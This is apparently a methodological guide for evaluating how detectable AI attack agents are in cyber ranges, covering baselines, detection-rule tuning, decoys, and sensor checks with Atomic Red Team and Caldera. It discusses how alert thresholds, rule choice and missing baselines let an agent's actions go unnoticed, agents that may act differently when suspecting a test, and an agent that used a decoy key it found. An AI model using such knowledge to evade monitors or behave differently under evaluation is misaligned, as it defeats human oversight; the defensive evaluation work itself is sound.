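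Uploading telemetry after the run suits evaluators who want cloud analysis but don't want a connection while the AI agent is active. Microsoft says Defender stores data on the computer and uploads it when the connection returns. Evaluators should first confirm that no data is lost when the computer is offline for as long as a real run. A program that the AI agent left behind could still try to use the connection, so the upload should also go through a restricted relay.

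A relay is justified when the evaluator wants to know how a cloud-dependent product would perform at a real company, because the other three options remove or delay part of what that company pays for. Prinos and Brush disabled cloud-delivered protection, so they measured a weaker version of Defender than many customers have.

### A company with no history

Behavioural detection often compares an action with a baseline of what a user or computer usually does. In a new range, even a fully connected product has no baseline, because the range's tenant (its separate area in the vendor's cloud service) starts empty.

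Suppose an administrator normally logs on to three servers, and an AI agent uses the same account on those three and nine others. With a month of records, the product can flag the nine unusual logons. A new tenant has no such records, so all 12 logons are unusual, and so is every legitimate one. The product might raise alerts on all of them, or none until it has collected enough data. Because a missing baseline can raise or lower the alert count, the evaluator should ask the vendor how each behavioural detector handles a new tenant.

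The problem affects expert judgement as well as automatic detection. In MITRE's 2025 cloud test, Sophos distinguished the attacker from administrators partly by how rarely a computer had run a command. Rarity is less useful for this in a week-old range, where almost every command is rare.

Prinos and Brush say their results depend partly on the users present and the build-up of activity, and their lab had no interactive users. They also cite Microsoft's advice to run new policies for 30 days without blocking, so that a company can add exceptions for its own software. An empty range has no ordinary activity on which to base those exceptions.

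Simulated activity can partly fix this. Scripts can log on during office hours, open documents, send email, run backups and do administrative work. They should run for several weeks before the first attack and continue during it. The product then has a baseline, and the evaluator can count false alarms.

However, scripts are more regular than people. If a simulated administrator runs the same five commands every morning, a sixth command will stand out more than it would among real administrators, who deal with different problems each day. This may make the AI agent seem easier to catch than it would be at a real company. Simulated activity inside one range also can't show how common a file is among the vendor's other customers.

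Rebuilding the range between runs also causes problems with the history the product keeps for each machine. If the product registers a rebuilt machine as new, it loses that machine's history. If the old record remains, it includes the previous attack, which might make the next one seem normal or leave the machine with a high risk score. An evaluator with enough licences can instead prepare several tenants with the same simulated month of activity and use each for one run.

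The effect of the history can be measured by running the same scripted attack in two new tenants, one with 30 days of simulated activity and one with none. Both need the same ordinary activity during the attack. Suppose the results are:

| | No history | 30 days of history |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about the attack | 19 | 12 |
| Alerts about ordinary activity | 60 | 6 |
| Share of alerts about the attack | 24% | 67% |

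The product without a history raised more alerts about the attack, but only because it raised more alerts overall. An analyst would have to read about four of its alerts to find one that mattered, compared with one or two in the tenant with a history.

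## Selecting and tuning detection rules

Two evaluators can record the same attack with the same sensors and still report different numbers of alerts if they enable different detection rules. Rules that suit one company may produce too many false alarms at another, so security teams normally adjust, or tune, the rules to their own network.

### What a rule contains

This invented example uses a simplified version of Sigma, the public rule format. It looks for someone guessing passwords:

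```
title:      Many failed logons from one computer
logsource:  Windows Security log
selection:  event 4625 (failed logon)
filter:     source address 10.0.5.20 (password audit server)
condition:  selection and not filter
threshold:  10 events from one source address in 5 minutes
level:      medium
```

The `logsource` line gives the data source. The condition matches every failed logon except those from one server, which the company uses to test its own passwords. The rule raises a medium-severity alert only when ten matching events from one computer occur within five minutes. In real Sigma files, the threshold goes in a separate rule that refers to the first one.

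Small changes to a rule can decide whether an attack triggers it. If an AI agent causes eight failed logons in five minutes, a rule with a threshold of five raises an alert, but one with a threshold above eight does not.

Elastic bases a rule's severity rating on how confident its team is that a match is suspicious or malicious. A dangerous action that administrators also perform every day may therefore get a low rating.

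A rule also needs the right fields in its data. Elastic's *Prebuilt rule components* warns that most of its rules still run when fields are missing, but may not raise the alerts they should. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a running rule works.

### Three public rule sets

| Rule set | What it covers | What runs after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | Logs from Windows, Linux, cloud services and other systems | Nothing, until a tool converts the rules for a particular SIEM |
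| Elastic's prebuilt rules | Logs, endpoint events, cloud services and network data | A few rules, such as the one that passes on alerts from Elastic Defend |
| Emerging Threats | Network traffic that Suricata inspects | The rules that the maintainers left active in the downloaded files |

The Emerging Threats ruleset has a free edition and a paid one from the security company Proofpoint. Its files contain some rules that the maintainers have switched off.

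Most of Elastic's rules do not run until someone installs and enables them. A new installation could therefore receive every event from a serious attack and raise almost no alerts. An evaluator should export the list of active rules from the version in use, because the defaults can change.

### How Elastic grades its rules

Elastic Security Labs describes a monthly automated process that grades 1,781 rules for noise, speed and threat coverage. The grades appear as tags:

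| Tag | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low, Medium, High, Unknown | How many alerts the rule usually produces |
| Performance | Fast, Normal, Slow, Very Slow, Unknown | How long the rule usually takes to run |
| Threat | A category such as ransomware, or a named campaign or malware family | What the rule detects |
| Profile | Recommended, Aggressive, Beta | How Elastic would prioritise the rule |

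Elastic's Profile tag marks a detection rule as Recommended or Aggressive. Recommended rules do well on a combination of severity, alert volume, computing load and coverage of a threat that Elastic tracks. Aggressive rules produce many alerts or do poorly on the same combination. Most rules have no Profile tag, and Elastic says this does not reflect their quality.

The grades are a reasonable starting point, but Elastic calculates them from the telemetry of all its customers, so a rule that is quiet elsewhere could be noisy in a particular range. A rule's speed also matters less in a range of 20 machines than in a large company, so a rule that Elastic grades as Aggressive only because it is slow might work well in the range.

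The tags can change, so "all Recommended rules" may refer to a different set after an update. In its documentation, Elastic also suggests that new users first exclude building-block rules, whose alerts feed other rules and are not meant for analysts to review, and then enable only rules of high or critical severity. Two teams could therefore both follow Elastic's advice and enable different rules.

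### Tuning in order

An evaluator can tune a rule set for a range in six steps:

1. Enable a published selection of rules, and save the list.
2. Run ordinary activity for several weeks without any attack. It should include backups, software updates, vulnerability scans and administrators' work, because these look most like an attack.
3. Count the alerts from each rule. They are all false positives, since nobody attacked the network.
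4. Add exceptions for harmless activity that keeps triggering a rule. An exception should name the program, account and computer together. An exception for the whole account would also hide an attacker who stole its password.
5. Adjust thresholds, using a limit on false positives chosen in advance.
6. Freeze the rules, then count false positives again during another week of ordinary activity.

The final week matters because exceptions written for the first few weeks will always look good when tested on those weeks. If the count rises sharply, the evaluator can go back to step 4, but will need a new week for the next check.

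Suppose the failed-logon rule raises 40 false alerts a week when its threshold is 5, 6 when it is 10, and 1 when it is 20. A team that allows two false alerts a week from each rule would choose 20. That keeps the alert queue short, but the rule will miss an attacker who makes 14 attempts. The best threshold depends on how much time the simulated company's analysts have.

Tuning a rule can greatly reduce the number of alerts it produces. Elastic (2025) describes a rule that looks for unusual internet activity by previously unseen programs. In December 2023, the original version averaged 4,660 alerts a month and a tuned version averaged 298. But the two versions ran at different customers, and those who update promptly may also have tidier networks, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

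Besides a rule's average alert count, Elastic considers the standard deviation of the counts divided by their mean. It treats a result below 0.2 as a sign that the rule needs tuning, because real attacks hit customers irregularly, while a bad rule produces alerts everywhere at a steady rate. One rule scored 5.62 after tuning, so Elastic made no further changes to it.

This score helps find rules that are noisy everywhere, but a high score is weak evidence that the alerts come from real attacks, because a harmless program that only a few customers use would also cause irregular alerts. The score is also little help with a single range, because there are no other networks to compare the range with.

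Incident records can also be used to judge rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studies Suricata rules at a commercial SOC, using incident reports and the alerts of two of its largest customers. It compares the rules that helped detect incidents with those that mainly produced noise. In a range, the attacker-side log can replace the incident reports.

### Why every rule looks precise in an empty range

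Precision is the share of a rule's alerts that are about a real attack:

precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

A range without ordinary users has very little that could trigger a false alert, so almost any rule, even a useless one, has precision close to 100%.

Suppose an agent logs on to other machines 30 times in a day, and 3 of those logons use an administrator's account from an unusual computer. One rule alerts on every logon, and another alerts only on the unusual ones. The second column of results also includes a day of ordinary work with 4,000 logons, 6 of them unusual but harmless.

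| Rule | Precision in an empty range | Precision with ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Every logon | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 4,030 (0.7%) |
| Unusual administrator logons | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |

In the empty range, the first rule looks better because it is just as precise and raises ten times as many alerts about the agent, but no company would keep it switched on.

An empty range also prevents tuning, because without false positives the evaluator has no reason to add an exception or raise a threshold. Every rule stays at its most sensitive, so an AI agent will seem easier to detect than it would be in a company that has had to make its rules less sensitive. Scripted users only partly solve this problem.

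### One run under three sets of rules

In a hypothetical run, an AI agent attacks a range with simulated users, and no tool blocks it. The evaluator applies three sets of rules to the telemetry saved from the run. The first contains every available rule, and the second contains only high-severity rules. For the third, tuned set, the evaluator has turned off the rule for network searches, because the company's inventory software kept triggering it, and raised the threshold for failed logons to 20.

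| Time | The agent's action | Severity | All rules | High severity only | Tuned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:04 | Searches the network for other computers | Low | Alert | None | None |
| 1:10 | Fails to log on 14 times in five minutes | Medium | Alert | None | None |
| 2:35 | Uses an administrator's account from an unusual computer | Medium | Alert | None | Alert |
| 5:40 | Gains control of the domain, which is its goal | No matching rule | None | None | None |
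| 5:52 | Creates a new domain administrator | High | Alert | Alert | Alert |

Suppose the evaluator calls a run stealthy if no rule raises an alert about the agent before it reaches its goal. The results are:

| | All rules | High severity only | Tuned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first alert about the agent | 4 minutes | 5 hours 52 minutes | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| Alerts about the agent | 4 | 1 | 2 |
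| Alerts about ordinary activity in six hours | 1,140 | 3 | 12 |
| Verdict | Not stealthy | Stealthy | Not stealthy |

The agent's actions were the same in all three columns. An evaluator who chose the rules after seeing the run could have reported either verdict, and a reader who saw only the verdict couldn't tell that the rules were chosen afterward.

The tuned set gives the most useful result. With all the rules enabled, the first alert on the attack came after four minutes, but the simulated users had already triggered about a dozen alerts by then. The high-severity set produces few enough alerts for a small team to handle, but it has no rules for most of the actions that an administrator might also perform, and attackers with stolen passwords rely on those actions.

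### When nobody notices the alert

A SOC has to find the alerts that relate to real attacks. In the study by Yang and colleagues that Prinos and Brush cite, these made up about 0.01% of alerts. At that rate, a SOC that receives 24,000 alerts a day would get 2.4 about real attacks, and one that receives 134,000 would get about 13.

Some of the other 99.99% may have been correct matches, since a rule can match a failed attack or a risky action that the company had approved. An analyst still has to spend time on each one to find out.

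Other organisations have far fewer alerts. Howard and Gigiano, of the managed security provider Everforth ECS, report that Elastic's SIEM generated about 287,000 alerts a month across seven customers, many of them duplicates. That is about 1,400 a day for each customer. Bousseaden writes in *Prioritizing Alerts Triage with Higher-Order Detection Rules* that 65 rules generate nearly 8,000 alerts a day for each of Elastic's production clusters, excluding building-block rules. These sources count different kinds of alert, so no single figure represents a typical workload.

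In the invented run, suppose the company's analysts have time to read 5% of the alerts from the full set of rules and pick them at random. The chance that they read at least one of the four about the agent is:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

With the tuned rule set, the analysts could read all 14 alerts from those six hours, including both alerts about the agent. This set raised fewer alerts about the agent but gave the analysts a much better chance of noticing it. The 19% is only an illustration, because real analysts start with the most severe alerts instead of choosing at random.

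Higher-order rules also make important alerts stand out, by raising an alert when several others concern the same computer, account or program. For example, Bousseaden describes rules that connect an alert on one machine with an alert about traffic from that machine. An evaluator should count higher-order alerts separately, because otherwise one action could add two alerts to the total.

Companies also use AI to sort alerts, and Elastic Security Labs reports raising the accuracy of its system from 60% to 92%. Accuracy can mislead when real attacks are rare. In the SOCs that Yang and colleagues studied, a program that dismissed every alert would have been about 99.99% accurate while missing every attack. An evaluator who adds an AI alert sorter to a range should report how many alerts about the agent it forwarded.

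### Why covering a technique does not cover every attack

Vendors often measure a rule set by the share of ATT&CK techniques it covers. In 2024, Virkud and colleagues found coverage of 48% to 55% across three vendors, which Prinos and Brush identify as Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because the vendors have had two years to add rules.

The study also found that two products can cover the same technique without detecting the same attacks, and this finding has aged better. For example, a vendor could use the failed-logon rule to mark the ATT&CK technique "Brute Force" as covered. But that technique also includes guessing passwords on the attacker's own computer against a stolen file of password hashes. This causes no failed logons on the company's network, so the rule could not detect it.

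A rule set with low technique coverage can still detect most attacks, because detecting any one of an attack's techniques can be enough to notice it. If an attack used ten techniques and the rule set had an independent 50% chance of detecting each one, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Real rules are not independent, since one missing log can disable many of them at once, but the calculation still shows that the share of techniques detected can be very different from the share of attacks detected.

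Newer research looks at whether companies' rules work. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports on a study by the security company Conifers of 14,652 detections among its customers. In the average organisation, 47% needed attention. Conifers found five kinds of fault:

- The rule contains an error and can never match the attack.
- The data it needs has stopped arriving or has changed format.
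- It searches the wrong part of the SIEM.
- It duplicates another rule.
- It produces so many alerts that analysts ignore it.

All of these rules still appeared as deployed on the customers' dashboards. The average customer had reliable detection for 64% of the techniques relevant to it. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 48% to 55% from 2024, because Conifers counted only relevant techniques and included all of a customer's tools. Conifers argues that companies need AI to close these gaps, so it has an interest in finding many of them.

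A separate report, described in SecureWorld's *'SIEM Sprawl' Makes It Tough for Security Teams to Detect What Matters*, examined more than 13,000 rules from hundreds of companies' SIEMs and also found gaps and redundant rules. If every rule in a range's SIEM works, that SIEM is probably better than many real ones.

### Keeping the rules fair

The evaluator should freeze the rules before the first AI model attacks the range, and needs proof that they didn't change afterward. Elastic Security Labs' *SOC case management and detection rule history in Elastic Security* describes a log, added in version 9.5, that records who changed a rule and when. Nobody can edit earlier entries. For other products, the evaluator can export the rules before and after the tests and compare the files.

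Elastic aims to release new rules every 14 days, so a month of testing could span two updates. A customer can copy the prebuilt rules, and Elastic says the copies do not receive updates. The evaluator should also check whether Elastic Defend is updating its own rules on each computer.

Automatic tuning is a newer risk, since Elastic 9.6 adds AI agents that can tune rules in the background. Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) reports that one setting permits selected actions without approval, although Elastic Security Labs promises that nothing changes without the customer's approval. Either way, an evaluator should switch these agents off, or require approval for every change and approve none until the tests are over.

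Some detection rules compare new events with earlier data, so their results can change between runs even when the rule text stays the same. For example, Elastic's rule for previously unseen programs could raise an alert in the first run but not in the second, because the stored data would already include the program. Some higher-order rules likewise report only the first alert of a given kind within a period such as five days. The evaluator should therefore restore the SIEM's data to the same saved state before each run.

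The person who tunes the rules should not see transcripts of AI runs on the range, just as a vendor should not know the attack path when it configures its product. The tuner may know what any company would know, such as which kinds of attacker are active and which public rules exist. An AI system that tunes rules is under the same restriction, and it must not learn from the alerts of one test run before the next.

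Rules written for AI attackers need separate treatment. Elastic Security Labs has published a search for the traces of five AI attack tools, which act in bursts of 2 to 25 seconds. Including this search would be reasonable in a test of a company that prepares for such attackers, but many companies won't have it yet. Reporting results with and without it shows how much it adds to detection.

The published results should include every active rule with its version, severity, threshold and exceptions. This is easy with Elastic's rules, because Elastic develops them in public. The drawback of publishing is that future AI models may be trained on the list, but the public rules are already available to them. An evaluator who plans to reuse the range can describe its exceptions in general terms and give reviewers the details privately.

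No evaluator can test every configuration. Prinos and Brush point out that Microsoft Defender has more than 100 basic settings, and even 100 settings with two options each would allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Two or three rule sets chosen in advance are enough to show whether a result depends heavily on the rules. If one AI model triggers fewer alerts than another under every set, the choice of rules probably does not explain the difference. If the order changes between sets, the evaluator should publish each result without calling either model stealthier.

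## Placing decoy credentials, files and hosts

Decoys cause few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, whereas even a well-tuned detection rule sometimes matches an administrator's ordinary work. An attempt to log on with a password that exists only as bait deserves attention, even though the same logon with a real account might look routine.

### How each kind of decoy reports a touch

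A honeytoken is a fake credential, file or account, and a honeypot is a fake computer or service. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) uses "honeypot" only for detailed systems that keep an attacker busy, and calls simpler imitations "decoy systems".

| Decoy | Example | What counts as a touch | Source of the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | A database password in an old script | An attempt to log on with it | A failed logon (event 4625), or the log of the service that receives the password |
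| Account | An unused account with an administrator's name | Any attempt to log on | A rule that looks for that account in logon events |
| File | A payroll spreadsheet in a shared folder | Opening or copying the file | File access (event 4663) |
| Host | A fake file server | A connection or an attempt to log on | The decoy's own software, or a network sensor |

The open-source program OpenCanary imitates network services and raises an alert when someone tries to log on. Other decoys depend on the range's logging. Windows doesn't log file reads by default, so an agent could read a decoy spreadsheet without creating an event. Some commercial honeytokens report by contacting a server on the internet, which fails in an isolated range.

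False alarms are rare, but backup programs and vulnerability scanners may touch decoys. The evaluator can exempt these programs by name. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, protected websites with decoys and sent a harmless program to follow the links after each attack. In 117 runs, their system never classified this program as an attacker, although it marked it as suspicious twice. The program did not log in or upload anything, so real visitors might cause more false alarms.

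Legitimate AI agents may be a new source of false alarms. In an experiment in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), one such agent had the correct access key in its instructions but used a decoy key it found on a debugging page, and the system cut off its access. Evaluators who use language models to simulate employees could see similar false alarms.

### Where to put them

A decoy is useful only if an intruder is likely to come across it. Good places include folders that every employee can read, scripts on a web server, saved connections on an administrator's workstation, and the part of the network that holds the domain controllers. One decoy can also lead to another. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) tested a layered arrangement in which fake credentials worked on fake hosts that held fake data.

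Ghifiardi's experiments illustrate how much placement matters. In one experiment, a small language model found a real key on a debugging page and used it to export protected records in both runs that had decoys, without requesting any of the decoys. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a decoy, which a different small model used in 19 of 20 runs.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of placement, because the instructions in the later experiment told the model where to look. That experiment also used a different model and task. But the comparison shows that an agent with a working route to its goal may have no reason to explore anything else.

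An evaluator who knows the only route through a range could guarantee an alert by putting a decoy on it. Whoever places the decoys, like whoever tunes the detection rules, should not know the planned attack or see transcripts of earlier runs. The evaluator should fix the positions before the first run and publish the number and type of decoys.

### The chance of at least one alert

Suppose a range has five decoys, and an agent touches each of them with probability 0.2. If the touches are independent, the chance of at least one alert in a run is:

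1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Touches are usually not independent, because the agent's route affects all of them. Imagine that in half of the runs the agent searches widely and touches each decoy with probability 0.4. In the other half, it goes straight to its goal and touches none. The average for each decoy is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one alert is now:

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 46%

If all five decoys are files in one folder, and the agent reads either all of them or none, the chance is only 20%. A scan has a similar effect on decoy hosts. It may reach every machine in a subnet within seconds, so five alerts from one scan are not independent signs of an intruder.

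Spreading decoys over different machines and stages of the attack makes whether an attacker touches one decoy less dependent on whether they touch another. Even so, the evaluator should count the runs with at least one decoy alert instead of calculating that number from the rate for each decoy.

### Experiments with human attackers

Most of the evidence about human attackers comes from red teams. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a case study in which three experts attacked a working research network. When they did not know about the decoys, they launched 83% of their exploits against decoys, which made up only 19% of the machines in that part of the network. The team preferred the computers that looked most vulnerable, and some decoys imitated an outdated version of Windows.

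The much larger Tularosa study gave each participant a separate copy of a network with 50 real machines. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 professional red teamers in four groups:

| | Not told about deception | Told that there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real machines | 35 people | 28 people |
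| 50 real machines and 50 decoys | 30 people | 30 people |

Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. This is good evidence that decoys give early warning, but not that they fooled everyone, because a single packet to a decoy triggered an alert. Attempts to log on to a decoy are better evidence that people believed it was real. At least 22 of the people who had not been told about deception tried to log on to one, compared with 11 of those who had.

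Of the commands that contained a network address, 52% named a decoy. Half of the machines were decoys, so choosing targets at random would have produced about the same figure. The decoys still took up effort, and the groups that faced them sent 25% less data to real machines than the groups without decoys.

People who received the warning also touched their first decoy sooner, after an average of 12 minutes compared with 21 for the others, and the researchers think they went looking for the deception. In the earlier case study, the experts were once told that the network contained decoys when it had none, and they confidently labelled real machines as fake.

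Participants had only a day to attack and faced no live defenders or consequences, so they may have been less careful than real intruders. An AI agent in a range works under similar conditions unless its instructions penalise alerts.

### What AI agents did

Singer and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten runs on a network without decoys and ten with each of three decoy arrangements. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested fixed traps against six models. They then built a system that uses a language model to create new decoys during an attack, and tested it against four models on 15 web applications.

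| Study | Decoys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | Fake hosts, with fake credentials and data in some runs | The agent spent 88% to 92% of its commands on decoys |
| Wang and colleagues | 13 fixed traps | On average, the traps influenced fewer than 20% of the agent's steps, measured over 20 steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Decoys created during the attack | Decoys absorbed 49.9% of the agent's actions |
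| Ghifiardi | A fake key in place of a real one | The agent used the key in 19 of 20 runs |

Agents touched decoys in all of these tests, but the rates measure different things, and the targets ranged from a single web service to a whole network. We can't use these rates to predict how often a current model would touch the decoys in a particular range, also because Ghifiardi's models were small and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far weaker than the models that now complete AISI's ranges.

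A touch also does not reveal what the agent believed. Roh and colleagues therefore examined the reports written by ARTEX, an AI attack framework that criminals and spies used in 2026. They ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 120 tasks with decoys, of which 110 produced valid runs. In 55 of those runs, the researchers found a planted fake secret in ARTEX's output:

- In 30 runs, ARTEX reported the secret as genuine.
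- In 7 runs, it recorded the secret but questioned it.
- In 18 runs, the secret appeared only in the raw output of a tool.

Ten of the reports described some item as a decoy or trap, but five of these still presented another planted secret as genuine. An agent that writes down its suspicion of one decoy may therefore still trust another. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys, though it may have touched one.

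These figures do not show how often agents become suspicious unprompted, because both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, and Opus 4.8 was also instructed to note any decoys it saw. The researchers classified the reports with the help of a language model, and no second person checked the labels independently.

### How decoys change a capability score

Decoys can lower an agent's score by using up its token budget. Suppose an agent needs 80 million tokens to complete a range and has a limit of 100 million. If it uses 30 million on decoys, it will run out before finishing, even though it has the skills to complete the range.

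Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of the 30 runs with them. This fits the idea that decoys distracted it, but the evidence is weak. If decoys made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance of both successes falling in the ten runs without them. In one of the three arrangements, the defender also restored machines that had contacted a decoy, which could stop an attack directly.

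The response to a decoy alert can matter more than the decoy. Once Roh and colleagues' system had confirmed that a visitor was an attacker, it sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the website. Opus 4.8 compromised the real website in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and 5 with it, while ARTEX did so in 20 without it and none with it. ARTEX's attack still worked on the copy in 14 of the 40 tasks, and a score based only on the real website would leave these out.

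Ghifiardi separated the effect of the decoy from the effect of fixing the original weakness. The model exported the protected records in all 20 runs when the page leaked a real key. It failed in all 20 runs when the page was removed, and in all 20 when the page contained a decoy key. Removing the real key was enough to prevent the theft, and the decoy added only an alert and a way to cut off the attacker.

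To measure distraction alone, an evaluator should leave every real machine and vulnerability in place, add the decoys, and switch off any automatic response to their alerts. The Tularosa researchers also added decoys instead of replacing real machines, partly because companies deploy decoys that way. The extra machines make the network larger and slower to search, which is part of how decoys work.

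### Realism and suspicion

Decoys may make a range stricter than most company networks, but recent, representative figures on their use are hard to find. OODA Loop's *Network Deception Techniques Cut Dwell Times, Says Report* reports that 55% of firms used them, based on a 2019 survey co-run by Attivo Networks, which sold deception products.

*Breaking Through Deception* (2025), a SANS paper, describes deception technology as underused, but its survey had only 20 respondents. The paper reports that installing and checking OpenCanary took less than 30 minutes, so technical difficulty is probably not the main obstacle to adoption. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has run trials with 121 organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, but the trials don't show how common decoys are elsewhere.

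Evaluators should treat decoys as an optional addition to the simulated company. Results with decoys apply to companies that use them, so claims about other companies are safer when based on results without decoys.

A model that suspects a decoy may also suspect that the whole network is a test, and act differently than it would in a real attack. This is a plausible inference, not an experimental finding. The closest human evidence comes from the Tularosa study, where red teamers who believed in the deception expressed more confusion and self-doubt (*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data*, 2021).

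The evaluator can look for this effect by searching the transcripts of runs with and without decoys for remarks about decoys and tests. The runs without decoys are essential because a model may suspect real machines, as the human experts did. The person who labels the remarks should not know which runs had decoys.

### Paired runs and separate alerts

Each run with decoys needs a matching run without them. Both should start from the same saved state of the range and use the same model, instructions, budget and detection rules. Alternating runs with and without decoys prevents a later change in a security product from affecting only one group. Deleting the decoy alerts from a recording can't replace a run without decoys, because the agent may have changed its route after touching a decoy.

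Suppose 20 pairs of runs give these results:

| | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reached its goal | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| At least one alert about the agent from ordinary rules | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| At least one decoy alert | Not applicable | 15 of 20 |
| At least one alert of either kind | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Median share of tokens spent on decoys | Not applicable | 22% |

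Ordinary security tools detected the agent in fewer than half of the runs, with or without decoys. If the evaluator published only the 17 of 20 figure, readers might think those tools detected it in most runs. The agent also reached its goal less often with decoys, but a difference of four successes could easily be chance, so the evaluator would need more pairs before concluding that the decoys lowered the agent's score.

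## Checking that the sensors work

When an AI agent takes over a network and the SIEM raises no alert, the agent may have done little that a defender could notice. It's also possible that a rule is missing, a monitoring program has stopped, or a log was lost before it reached the SIEM. All four look the same on the alert screen, so an evaluator has to perform known actions and check whether each one is recorded, reaches the SIEM and triggers an alert.

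*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for security researchers, recommends measuring sensor coverage before detection performance and giving the denominator of every percentage.

### Single actions with Atomic Red Team

Atomic Red Team is a free library of atomic tests published by the security company Red Canary. Each ATT&CK technique has its own folder, which holds the test definitions in two files, one for software to read and one for people. Each test has a description, which includes the operating systems it supports, and instructions for running it. Many tests also list the files or programs they depend on and the steps to reverse their changes.

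According to Atomic Red Team's *Getting started*, testers need permission from the network's owner and a machine that resembles the real ones, with its security product active. They install the test's dependencies, run the test, note what the product collected and then clean up.

A companion program, Invoke-Atomic, automates these steps and writes a log that testers can compare with their detections. Donohue's *Invoke-Atomic leaves the nest* describes a test that failed because the computer lacked a program the test needed. Invoke-Atomic identified the missing program and installed it, and the test then worked. An evaluator who overlooked such a failure would blame the sensors for missing an action that never happened.

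The evaluator should therefore confirm each action by its effect, for example by checking that a new account exists. In *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques*, Varunsegar (2026) chose tests this way instead of relying on the success codes that programs return. Several tests failed for an ordinary user but worked with administrator rights. Another failed even with an administrator's password until Varunsegar changed one Windows setting. Varunsegar also kept some tests that were expected to fail. Such tests are useful in a range too, because an AI agent will make many failed attempts and the sensors should record them.

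Preparing a computer for the tests can create a gap in its defences. The security vendor LimaCharlie offers a tool that runs atomic tests. On Windows, the tool's preparation step adds an exclusion to Microsoft Defender. A separate clean-up step removes the exclusion, but LimaCharlie warns that it may only partly succeed. If the exclusion stays, Defender will ignore part of the computer during the AI run.

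### Chained attacks with Caldera

Caldera performs a series of actions that can depend on one another. On each computer, the evaluator installs a small program that regularly checks the Caldera server for instructions. *Learning the terminology*, from Caldera's documentation, calls a single action an ability and a group of abilities an adversary profile. An operation runs a profile on a group of computers, and a component called a planner sets the order of the abilities.

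Caldera connects the steps through facts, which are pieces of information about a computer. For example, one step might find a username, which Caldera can then insert into a later step. If the first step finds nothing, Caldera skips the steps that need the username. So if an alert is missing late in an operation, the step that should have triggered it may simply not have run. The evaluator can check this in the operation report.

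Atomic tests are better for finding a broken sensor, because little else in each test can go wrong. Chained operations can also test rules that combine several events, such as a remote logon followed by a new process. MITRE's *Caldera* includes a plugin that loads Atomic Red Team's tests, so a team can reuse them in a chain. *CyberClear* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that reconstruct attacks, uses both tools in a range with Sysmon, Linux audit logs and Zeek.

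Some of Caldera's settings affect the evidence. Caldera's *Basic Usage* lists a default action that clears a computer's command history when Caldera's program first connects. An evaluator who wants complete records should switch this off. Clean-up steps run in reverse order after an operation, but the operator can skip them. The program also contacts its server every few seconds during an operation, which may trigger alerts from a network sensor. Those alerts don't show whether the sensor detected the attack steps, so they don't count towards coverage.

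Caldera's server has only basic security features, and MITRE strongly recommends keeping it off the internet. An AI agent that took over the server could control every computer running Caldera's program, so the evaluator should remove the server and the program before the agent starts.

Caldera is moving from MITRE to the Apache Software Foundation. It entered the foundation's programme for new projects on 19 December 2025, according to the foundation's *Caldera Project Incubation Status*, and MITRE (2026) plans to stay involved in its development.

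### A coverage table for three machines

The results below are invented. The evaluator ran five atomic tests on each of three machines, with every security product in detect-only mode. The delay is the time from the action to the alert.

| Host | Technique | Action succeeded | Event recorded | Event reached the SIEM | Alert raised | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | Create an account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 s |
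| Workstation | Schedule a task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Workstation | Run a script | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 35 s |
| Workstation | Guess a password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 min 10 s |
| Workstation | Archive files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 s |
| File server | Create an account | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| File server | Schedule a task | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| File server | Run a script | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
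| File server | Guess a password | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| File server | Archive files | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| Linux server | Create an account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 45 s |
| Linux server | Schedule a task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Linux server | Run a script | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 min |
| Linux server | Guess a password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 min 20 s |
| Linux server | Archive files | No | – | – | – | – |

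The last test failed because the Linux server lacked a required program, so it is not evidence about the sensors. The machines recorded all 14 of the other actions, the SIEM received records of 9, and the rules raised alerts on 7 (50%).

The file server has a forwarding fault. Its own log contains all five events, so the audit policy works, but none reached the SIEM. Changing the detection rules would therefore not help. The evaluator should check whether the forwarding program is running and whether a firewall is blocking its connection.

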